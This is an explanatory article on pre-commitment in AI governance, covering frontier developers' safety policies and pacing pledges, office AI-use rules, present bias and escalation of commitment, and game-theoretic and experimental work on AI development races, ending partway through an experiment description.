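# Pre-commitment in AI governance: how developers and small organisations decide in advance when to slow down or stop

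## What a pre-commitment is and what it is made of

A pre-commitment is a decision made now that fixes what one will do later, or makes it hard to change. For example, a saver makes one by locking money away until retirement. AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and office rules by which people try to control how AI is built and used. Most of the writing on pre-commitment in this field concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Far more organisations only use those companies' products, and they can write the same kind of rules.

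In November 2026, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced new restraints on the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the wording in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and thinks 14 days is absurdly short.

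The office rule is an invented example for a six-person accountancy practice that uses a chatbot to draft letters and summarise tax guidance. If one of the chatbot's mistakes reaches a client, everybody stops using it for client work that day. The practice manager lets them start again once she has found out how the mistake got past the person who signed the letter, and has changed the check.

The stakes could hardly be further apart, but both rules come apart into the same six pieces.

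| Part | Anthropic's waiting period | The accountancy practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | A chatbot mistake reaches a client |
| Way of measuring it | An assessment of the new model's capabilities | Client complaints, plus a monthly rereading of ten letters |
| Response | No use of the model in capability research; safety and security work may go on | No use of the chatbot for client work |
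| Who decides | Anthropic | The practice manager |
| Restart condition | 14 days have passed | The manager has found and closed the gap in the check |
| Cost of breaking it | Public embarrassment | The manager's standing with her staff |

The trigger is different from the measurement used to detect it, and the difference matters most when nobody can safely observe the trigger itself. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example. Its trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The direct test, which nobody can run, would give determined amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Developers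 can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions about biology and chemistry that are much easier than the real task.

A model that fails the easy questions is unlikely to be a useful weapons adviser, but a model that gets them right may or may not be one. To deal with this uncertainty, Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the response begins when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. A company may even rely on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

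The accountancy practice has the same problem on a smaller scale. If nobody rereads the letters, the trigger fires only when a client complains, and clients who rely on the practice for tax advice are unlikely to spot errors in it.

The response in Karnofsky's example is mostly a set of safeguards rather than a stop. A developer whose model has the dangerous ability may release it only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The developer must also keep the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even store it, until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development once the warning signs appear.

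Anthropic's announcements of November 2026 contain two different rules for when to resume after stopping. Nobody can dispute when the 14-day wait is over, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. Amodei also postponed the first stage of training for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that he said the delay would continue if safety progress by then did not satisfy the company. This condition has the advantage of being tied to the reason for stopping, but the company that wants to resume also decides whether the condition has been met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check when the security work counts as ready.

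Developers sometimes leave out some of these pieces. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised the frameworks of five large developers for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The thresholds and decision authority correspond to the measurement and the person who decides in the table above. The lack of independent audits matters for the last row, because a developer faces little penalty for a breach that nobody can detect.

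### Plans, promises and binding arrangements

A rule made in advance can be a plan, a promise or a binding arrangement, depending on the consequences of breaking it. A plan can be dropped without penalty. If a practice manager means to reread ten letters a month and gives it up in March, nobody has a grievance. A promise is made to other people, and whoever breaks it loses some of their trust. A binding arrangement removes the option of breaking the rule or attaches a penalty that does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, the practice could give its IT supplier the only administrator password, with instructions to switch the chatbot off on any report of an error. Or it could write the monthly check into its contracts and owe clients a refund whenever it skips one.

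The same policy can move along this scale over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the unconditional form of that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments" but public goals, on which the company will grade itself openly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the February rewrite "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and pointed out that Anthropic can change the contents at any time. That is slightly too harsh on the roadmap, because a company that has to report missing a goal it published faces some consequence, though a small one.

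California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A company that breaches its own policy may therefore also breach the law. The requirement is less strict than it sounds, because the developer writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes the revision and its reasons.

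The theory of pre-commitment predates its use in AI governance. In his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster took his central case from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, but knew it would make him want to steer towards them. He had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begged for release. Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out a decision at one time in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision later. He also required the earlier act to set some process going in the outside world, as Ulysses did with the ropes and the deafened crew, so a firm intention alone is not enough. And the earlier act has to meet less resistance than the later one would have met without it, or binding oneself gains nothing.

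By that standard, a plan is not self-binding, and a public promise is only weakly so, because the outside process consists of other people's disappointment. Elster later came to doubt that the idea carries over from persons to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others rather than themselves, and that a society, unlike a person, has almost nothing outside itself to enforce the constraint. The first worry applies directly to companies, because the executives who sign a policy may not be the ones who have to obey it. The second applies less, since courts, regulators, investors and customers are all outside a company.

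Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued that binding yourself can change what other people do, which is a reason to do it even when you face no temptation. His 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to the buyer and $15,000 to anyone else. Any price in between suits both sides, so the haggling could end anywhere in that range. If the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away (20,000 − 17,000 − 5,000). The seller can see this and settles for $16,000, so the buyer gains by making higher prices worse for himself.

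The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and has not already made a similar one. If both have committed to incompatible prices, the sale falls through and both lose. A secret pre-commitment may therefore help the person who makes it stick to a decision, but it cannot influence anyone else.

### How the idea entered AI governance

The proposal came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals until late 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR's work in 2023 and the first pilot to September of that year. The pilot was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose first version is dated 19 September 2023. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, Anthropic was to adopt stricter safeguards, such as misuse filters and protection of the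 weights against theft. Such a document is generally called a frontier safety policy.

The British government took up the idea within weeks. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a Department for Science, Innovation & Technology release issued just before the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, recommended that developers set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined them later.

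By December 2025, the date of METR's latest full count, twelve companies had a policy of this kind: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still relied on that count in July 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Minimax and three others as Seoul signatories without a policy. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

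Not all twelve policies are pre-commitments in the full sense. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight; Cohere's had neither. The tally also predates changes to Anthropic's policy, which was then at version 2.2. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the ninth since 2023.

Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, and his September 2024 paper described its general form, which it called an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them. His main argument for this form is that people can accept it without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Someone who thinks AI could soon coach amateurs through building a weapon can expect the commitment to produce real safeguards soon,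 while someone who thinks this will happen in fifty years, or never, can expect it to produce little beyond some testing. Karnofsky also argued that a company that knows which safeguards it will need can start hiring for them years in advance.

The compromise depends on both camps recognising the trigger when it comes. If they don't, they will go from arguing about when the danger will arrive to arguing about whether it has, with far more money depending on the answer. Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious weakness. The company had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk across companies and governments, but Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of the policy, reported that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was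 high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. This form of commitment therefore worked inside the company, where one party could decide to err on the safe side, but was much less effective at persuading anyone else.

### The organisation that only uses AI

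An AI use policy is an organisation's written rules on which AI tools its people may use, for what, and under which checks. The organisation is a customer of the developers and builds no AI itself. The accountancy practice cannot retrain its chatbot or test it for dangerous capabilities, and the supplier may replace the underlying model without asking. The practice controls only its own conduct, so its triggers have to be things that people in the office can notice, such as a wrong figure in a client's letter, a confidential file in a chat window, a change in the supplier's terms, or a colleague's use of an unapproved tool (unsanctioned AI use).

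Much of an AI use policy consists of standing rules, such as "Never paste a client's tax number into the chatbot", which apply every day. A pre-commitment is an additional line that sets out what the office will do when something goes wrong or changes. Without the line about mistakes, the six accountants would have to decide what to do with the chatbot while dealing with an angry client on the phone and a filing deadline that week.

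## Why a rule set early can hold when a decision under pressure does not

When the angry client rings, the six accountants know more than they did when they wrote their policy, but they may well make a worse decision. One reason is time inconsistency, the economists' term for preferring one option in advance and the opposite when the moment comes, without having learned anything that would justify the change.

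Suppose a company is about to launch a customer-service chatbot. A safety check would delay the launch by a week and cost £10,000 in sales, but it would prevent mistakes that would cost about £16,000 over the following year. The team gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to anything later.

| When the team decides | Weighted cost of the check | Weighted benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
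| Six months before launch | £5,000 | £8,000 | Run the check |
| The week before launch | £10,000 | £8,000 | Skip it |

The check is equally useful in both rows. At planning time, the delay and the savings both lie in the future, so the team halves both. In launch week, the delay is immediate, so it counts in full, while the savings still count for half. This extra weight on the present is called present bias. Ordinary impatience would leave the decision the same on both dates. If the team took 2% off every cost and benefit for each month of waiting, deciding six months earlier would shrink both figures in the same proportion.

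At planning time, the team can protect the check by setting a fine for launching without it. In launch week the check looks like a net loss of £2,000, so a £3,000 fine is enough to change the decision if it is due at once. If the fine came out of next year's bonus, the team would count it as only £1,500 and skip the check anyway. A rival's launch date could raise the cost of a week's delay to £14,000. The check would still look like a net gain of £1,000 six months ahead, but the fine would have to exceed £6,000.

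In *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster lists another device, making an option available only after a delay. This would work in the example. If the team must wait two days after asking to launch without the check, the launch is still in the future when the team decides, so it again halves both figures.

A group can be present-biased even when none of its members is, as Jackson and Yariv (2014) showed in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, so adding people to a decision may not cancel out one person's present bias. Imagine two founders who average their views. One takes 10% off the value of anything for each month of waiting and the other takes off 50%. Their average weight is 0.70 after one month and 0.53 after two, so it falls by 30% in the first month and 24% in the second. Between the tenth month and the eleventh it falls by only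 about 10%. The impatient founder strongly affects the average for next month but barely affects it for next year, because she places almost no value on anything that far away.

In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three quarters of the participants who acted as planners for a group showed a present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Their later paper, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), proved more generally that if members differ at all in their patience, any efficient way of combining their preferences is inconsistent over time unless one member dictates. The inconsistency arises when the group works out its preferences afresh at each meeting. A group does not reverse itself if it keeps to the weights it gave members' preferences when it made the plan, and a written rule is one way to do that.

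### Money already spent

A team that does run the check may still ignore a bad result. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because one has already put so much into it. Say the company has spent £90,000 on the chatbot when the check shows that it invents refund rules. Repairs would cost £40,000 and the finished product would bring in £25,000. The £90,000 is gone either way, so carrying on would lose another £15,000. The team may carry on anyway, because stopping would mean admitting that the £90,000 was a mistake.

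Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, emphasise this wish for self-justification. Earlier research found that people are less willing to cut back if they made the original decision, have already spent money or time on it, or feel threatened by the bad news. All three are likely to apply to a manager who championed a product and is now reading its test results.

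The business school ESCP advises managers to announce, before a project starts, the largest loss they will accept. A manager who stops at that figure is keeping her word, so nobody can easily accuse her of inconsistency. She also chose the figure before she had any spending to justify.

### What experiments on if-then plans found

Psychologists have tested the weakest kind of pre-commitment, a mere plan of the form "if Y happens, I will do X". They call it an implementation intention. A person with only a goal has not decided when or how to act. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan creates a strong mental link between the situation and the response, so that meeting the situation prompts the action.

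Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 review, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants. Adding an if-then plan to a goal improved achievement by 0.65 standard deviations (d = 0.65). If results follow a bell curve, the average planner did better than about 74% of people without a plan. The plans also helped people disengage from failing courses of action, which is the most relevant use here.

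*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) extended the analysis to 642 tests. The effects ranged from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66 across outcomes involving thoughts, feelings and behaviour. At the lower end, the average planner did better than only about 61% of the comparison group. Effects were larger when the plan had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed it and when they badly wanted to reach the goal. An organisation that writes a rule and never mentions it again should therefore expect a smaller effect than these averages.

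Most of this research concerns individuals. Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2012) argue in *Collective Action Control by Goals and Plans* that groups also fail to act on intentions they are committed to and able to carry out. In their 2015 paper, they tested if-then plans on groups facing a failing project.

In the first experiment, 39 groups of three students each played a city council committee that was paying for a kindergarten. They made three investment decisions as the news worsened from four points in the project's favour and none against to one in favour and three against, including oil in the sandpit. Every group adopted the goal of making the best decision each time. Some groups also planned that if they were about to invest, they would judge the project as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. The others resolved to judge it the same way, but did not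 tie this to the moment when they were about to invest.

Both kinds of group began by investing similar shares of their budgets, but only the groups with the if-then plan later cut back. The plan's effect on how spending changed explained about 18% of the variation left over by the experiment's other factors (partial eta squared = 0.176). Both had the same advice, which suggests that the if-then form itself made the difference.

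The second experiment used 138 students in 46 groups and added a control condition with no goal. Groups with the if-then plan kept their spending steady, while the others increased theirs (partial eta squared 0.107). The evidence here is weaker. In the last round the planners spent significantly less than the control groups (p = 0.039), but the difference between the planners and the goal-only groups was not significant (p = 0.081). The goal-only groups had also not been given the advice about neutral observers, so any difference between them and the planners could come from that advice rather than from the if-then form.

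The if-then plans restrained spending, but no group in either experiment stopped building the kindergarten. Every group invested at least half its budget, the amount needed to continue the project as planned. Wieber and colleagues argue that this was reasonable because nothing in the scenario suggested that the project was doomed. Still, the experiments don't show whether if-then plans can get a group to stop altogether, which an AI policy may require.

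The students also differed from people running a company in ways that probably make the results look too good. They barely knew one another, had formed the plan shortly before using it, and received €13 or course credit whatever they decided. None of them had a career, a bonus or investors that depended on the kindergarten. On the other hand, a company can add penalties and outside checks that the students did not have. *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment* came closer to real companies, using realistic scenarios with 460 experienced managers from marketing and from research and development. But it examined how a manager's department affects escalation, so it does not show whether if-then plans would help such managers.

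### The rule may be wrong

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view of pre-commitment as a calm decision that prevents heated ones. But the calm decision is also the less informed one. A rule written in March may stop a harmless product in September, or do nothing about a danger nobody had foreseen.

The experiments are weaker evidence on this point than they seem. According to the German Research Foundation (DFG) project page *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, abandoning the project was the correct answer in all previous studies. Researchers counted a measure as effective whenever people invested less or stopped sooner, so a measure that made people quicker to quit all projects, including good ones, would also have counted as effective.

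If-then plans may also have a drawback. In the two experiments reported in *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity*, they helped participants learn the right responses to signals but made them perform worse in a later test. The researchers had expected worse performance only where an outcome's value had changed, making the old response wrong. Performance was worse whether or not the value had changed, so the result is a reason for caution about if-then plans but does not show that rigidity caused the harm.

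False alarms are often affordable. If a day without the chatbot costs the accountants £500 and a repeated tax error would cost £10,000, stopping saves money on average if more than one alarm in twenty is real. A danger missing from the list is harder to deal with, because people may come to treat the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong, even though the rule leaves them free to stop for other reasons.

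An organisation can also let people change the rule, as long as a change cannot take effect while they are most tempted to make it. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, the Spanish version of an essay on constitutions, describes how countries do this. In Norway, one parliament must propose a constitutional amendment and another must adopt it. One Bulgarian procedure requires three votes on three different days. A company could likewise allow changes to its launch rules at any time but have them take effect 60 days later.

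The delay before a rule can be changed has to be long enough to matter. Elster notes that when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. But a rule that nobody can change is also dangerous. Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848, compared his countrymen to lunatics who should not be tied up, in case the restraint enraged them.

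Another solution, used in monetary policy, is to give the decision to someone who is not tempted to break the promise. A government that promises zero inflation is tempted to allow some once unions and employers have agreed wages on the strength of that promise, because inflation would then lower real wages and create jobs. Elster argues that a fixed rule for the money supply would leave too little room for surprises, and that a rule covering every contingency would be impossibly complex. The board of an independent central bank can instead use its judgement without facing the government's temptation. In a company, the rule could say that a failed check stops the launch, and leave the decision to resume to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch date. That person may prove disastrously inflexible. For a central bank with that problem, Elster would let a large majority of the legislature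 dismiss the board.

### An organisation is not one person

Unlike Ulysses, the people who write constitutions or company policies are often not bound by their own rules. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits his change of mind on this point largely to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that political actors only ever want to bind others, never themselves. Elster considers the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view, and adds that even Ulysses constrained others by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

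*Ulises revisitado* uses the example of the French constitution of 1791. Louis XVI had threatened the constituent assembly with troops, so the assembly barred him from stationing regiments within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. The king had no part in making this rule. A majority can also bind its opponents in a similar way. If 51% of an assembly favours strong property rights but expects to lose its majority, it can require a 67% vote to repeal them.

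In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster traces the problem to a difference between persons and societies. Part of a person plans ahead and can restrain the impulsive parts, but no group in society has a natural claim to speak for the whole. Pelc (2026), in an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Employees face that question when the safety policy requires them to wait but the chief executive tells them to launch.

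Companies are better able than societies to bind themselves, because a board can state in writing which instruction takes precedence. Such a rule can bind even the person in charge. Spinoza, whom Elster quotes, observed that kings usually tell their judges to apply the law even against the king. Elster accepts some cases of collective self-binding. In 1989–90, for example, Hungary's constituent assembly created a court that could strike down parliament's laws.

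A rule that mainly binds people other than its author can still prevent harm, but those people have less reason to keep it in force, and the author has less reason to consider the burden it imposes. One test is to ask what the author loses when the rule is triggered. If the practice manager bans the chatbot after a mistake but keeps every deadline, her staff have to work overtime. If she also promises to postpone the deadlines, she has to explain the delay to clients herself.

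Even a rule that binds its author depends on what the author wanted when writing it. Elster expects constitution-makers to guard against sudden passions but not against their permanent ones. Bulgaria's 1991 constitution protected minorities less than any other new constitution in Eastern Europe, because the majority in the assembly shared the public's hostility to Turks. The protection it did contain owed much to pressure from the Council of Europe. Similarly, if the chatbot team had valued the check at £8,000 instead of £16,000, it would have rejected the check even six months before launch and would have had no reason to write the rule.

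## When one company's promise can slow a race

A launch date, money already spent and a manager's pride can all make a rule harder to keep from inside the organisation. Frontier developers also face pressure from rivals, who may keep going while a developer that pauses falls behind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why firms find it so hard to slow down together when they would all prefer to.

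### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each can race or pace, where pacing means developing no faster than its safety work allows. If both pace, they split the market evenly. If only one races, it takes 80 and leaves 20, but there is a 0.2 probability of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, they split the market evenly, but the probability of disaster rises to 0.4. A lone racer can expect 64 (0.8 × 80) and its rival 16 (0.8 × 20), while two racers can expect 30 each (0.6 × 50).

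| Low-risk game (A's payoff, B's payoff) | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| A races | 64, 16 | 30, 30 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (64 against 50) or races (30 against 16). The same is true for B, so both race and get 30 each, although both could have had 50 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A promises to pace, whatever B does. B would earn 50 by pacing and 64 by racing, so it races. A ends up with 16, instead of the 30 it would have earned without the promise. But the promise also lowers the probability of disaster from 0.4 to 0.2, which benefits the rest of the world. A firm that cares about outsiders might accept the loss of 14 if it values the harm a disaster would do to them at more than 70, because a 0.2 reduction in the probability would then be worth more than 14.

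A conditional promise changes B's choice. If A promises to do whatever B does, B can no longer get 64 by racing while A paces. B now gets 50 by pacing and 30 by racing, so it paces.

It is easy to believe that A will race if B races, since A would want to do so anyway. A's promise to pace if B paces is harder to believe, because A could then get 64 by racing instead of 50 by pacing. B will trust A only if A would lose more than 14 by breaking the promise, whether through a fine, a contractual penalty or lost customers.

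A also has to see what B is doing in time to respond. If A does so with probability q, B can expect 30q + 64(1 − q) from racing, which is less than 50 only if q is above 14/34, or about 0.41. Imperfect monitoring can therefore be enough, but if A would catch B only one time in three, B would still race. False alarms are dangerous too, because a firm that wrongly thinks its rival is racing will start the race itself.

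The penalty also has to grow with the prize. If the market grows to 1,000, the penalty for breaking the promise must exceed 140. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe this problem for governments, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One method, which they call tying hands, is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise, for example by making it in public. They doubt that reputational damage would be enough, because the gains from powerful AI could be enormous. The people who made the promise may also leave or change their minds.

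A firm can commit to slowing down by giving up resources it could use to race. For example, if it leases out its spare chips for a year, it cannot use them to race during that year, however large the market becomes.

### When the danger is greater

Keep the same market, but raise the probability of disaster to 0.5 if one firm races and 0.6 if both do.

| High-risk game (A's payoff, B's payoff) | B paces | B races |
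|---|---|---|
| A paces | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| A races | 40, 10 | 20, 20 |

If B paces, A now prefers to pace too (50 against 40), but if B races, A still prefers to race (20 against 10). Pacing together and racing together are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should pace if it thinks B is more likely to pace than to race.

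If a firm racing alone has a 0.375 probability of disaster, its expected payoff is 80 × 0.625 = 50, the same as it could get by pacing. Above that probability, neither firm is tempted to race if it trusts its rival to pace, so a fine does little. Each firm instead needs assurance that the other will pace. Even an unconditional promise from A works if B believes it, because B would rather pace alongside A than race alone.

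Real companies may disagree about the danger. Suppose A believes the high-risk numbers and B believes the low-risk ones. B would exploit an unconditional promise by A to slow down, since B thinks racing is the better choice whatever A does. But a promise to match B's choice would work, and A would need no penalty to keep it, because by its own estimates it is better off slowing down when B does. A company that sincerely fears a disaster is therefore a more credible partner than one that does not, provided its rivals can tell the fear is sincere.

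### Races in which firms can respond

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) is an early formal model of AI races. In the model, each developer decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of arriving first pushes them to give up more. Because developers can't react to one another, the model can't represent a promise to match another developer's level of safety.

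*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Under this model's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a certain distance beyond the safe level, but then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, both advance only as fast as safety research does. If they are level with each other but far beyond the safe level, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

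Whether the strategy holds depends on the risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the profit from racing as much as the actual rate, which may rise over time. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed.

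| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; both earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; always racing is no longer the best reply to a rival that always races |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down unconditionally while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced.

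Both worked games resemble the middle row, since pacing together beats racing together but racing is the best reply to a racer. In the low-risk game, pacing needed a penalty of more than 14. In the continuous race, fast, reliable observation makes a penalty unnecessary. A rival sees at once when a firm speeds up and speeds up too, so the firm never collects the 64. Fudenberg and Koh show that, as long as the hazard stays below a ceiling, firms that start level can sustain permanent pacing whenever each earns at least as much from it as from a race. Each firm paces until somebody departs from the plan, and then races for good.

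Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their work. Suppose rivals see a model only when it is released, six months after its developer built it, and a firm that does safety research develops at half speed. A firm that secretly races will be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap. In the middle range of danger, firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress earlier, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

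Faster information can, however, sometimes discourage firms from stopping early. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that cannot start again once they stop. In the model, slow news can leave both firms racing until disaster is certain. Quicker news tempts each firm to let the other stop first and to follow only once the stop is confirmed. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make waiting more attractive and so prevent an early stop, and stopping first becomes safe again only if detection is faster still. A promise can therefore also settle who goes first, if one firm binds itself to stop on a date that others can check.

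### How much one firm's restraint achieves

A lone promise has less effect when there are more than two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs spend half their computing power on making their AI more capable and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. The common limit that maximises the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%.

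If only one lab in the model adopts that limit, almost stopping its capability research, its rivals reduce their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the common limit would bring. The promise is unconditional, since each lab sets one research share for the whole period and can't promise to match the others as they go.

Rivals may speed up when one lab slows a little. In a nearly even race between N labs, they slow down only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. That threshold is 3 times with three labs and 15 times with five. If the prize falls between those two thresholds, the same modest promise could slow rivals in a three-lab race but speed them up in a five-lab race.

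Gan also calculates how much another month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a lab accepts it. Under the common limit, the threshold is 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires 8.25 points. It counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points, and fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be to produce such a race, not how strong it is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the common limit would lower it to 3.8%, so coordination would still help, but by less.

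A developer can try to limit the disadvantage of keeping a promise by limiting the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a lab that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to reach each milestone at most 12 months late. The deadline stands in for the lab's lead over a rival, who does not otherwise appear in the model.

The lab would need 18 months at full speed, and its promise to limit the delay gives it 30. Even if it put all its computing power into safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to bring the final model's risk under the ceiling. If that research were less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30), the lab could not keep both promises under any plan. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a company that promises both safety and a limited delay should say beforehand which promise takes priority.

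The leader may have more time than its lead suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. A short pause by a clear leader is therefore less dangerous than the worked games imply. But a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in only 4.4 months.

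This margin shrinks during a joint pause because both sides keep adding computing power. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly resumed at month 24 would catch up in 5.74 months. The monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost only while catching up would take more than 6.89 months, so the agreement holds until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. A promise to match can therefore stop working even if nobody breaks it, and a long pause needs better monitoring as it goes on.

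### An experiment on racing

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

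The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk rose with the player's share of Unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group (97, 105 and 136 people respectively).

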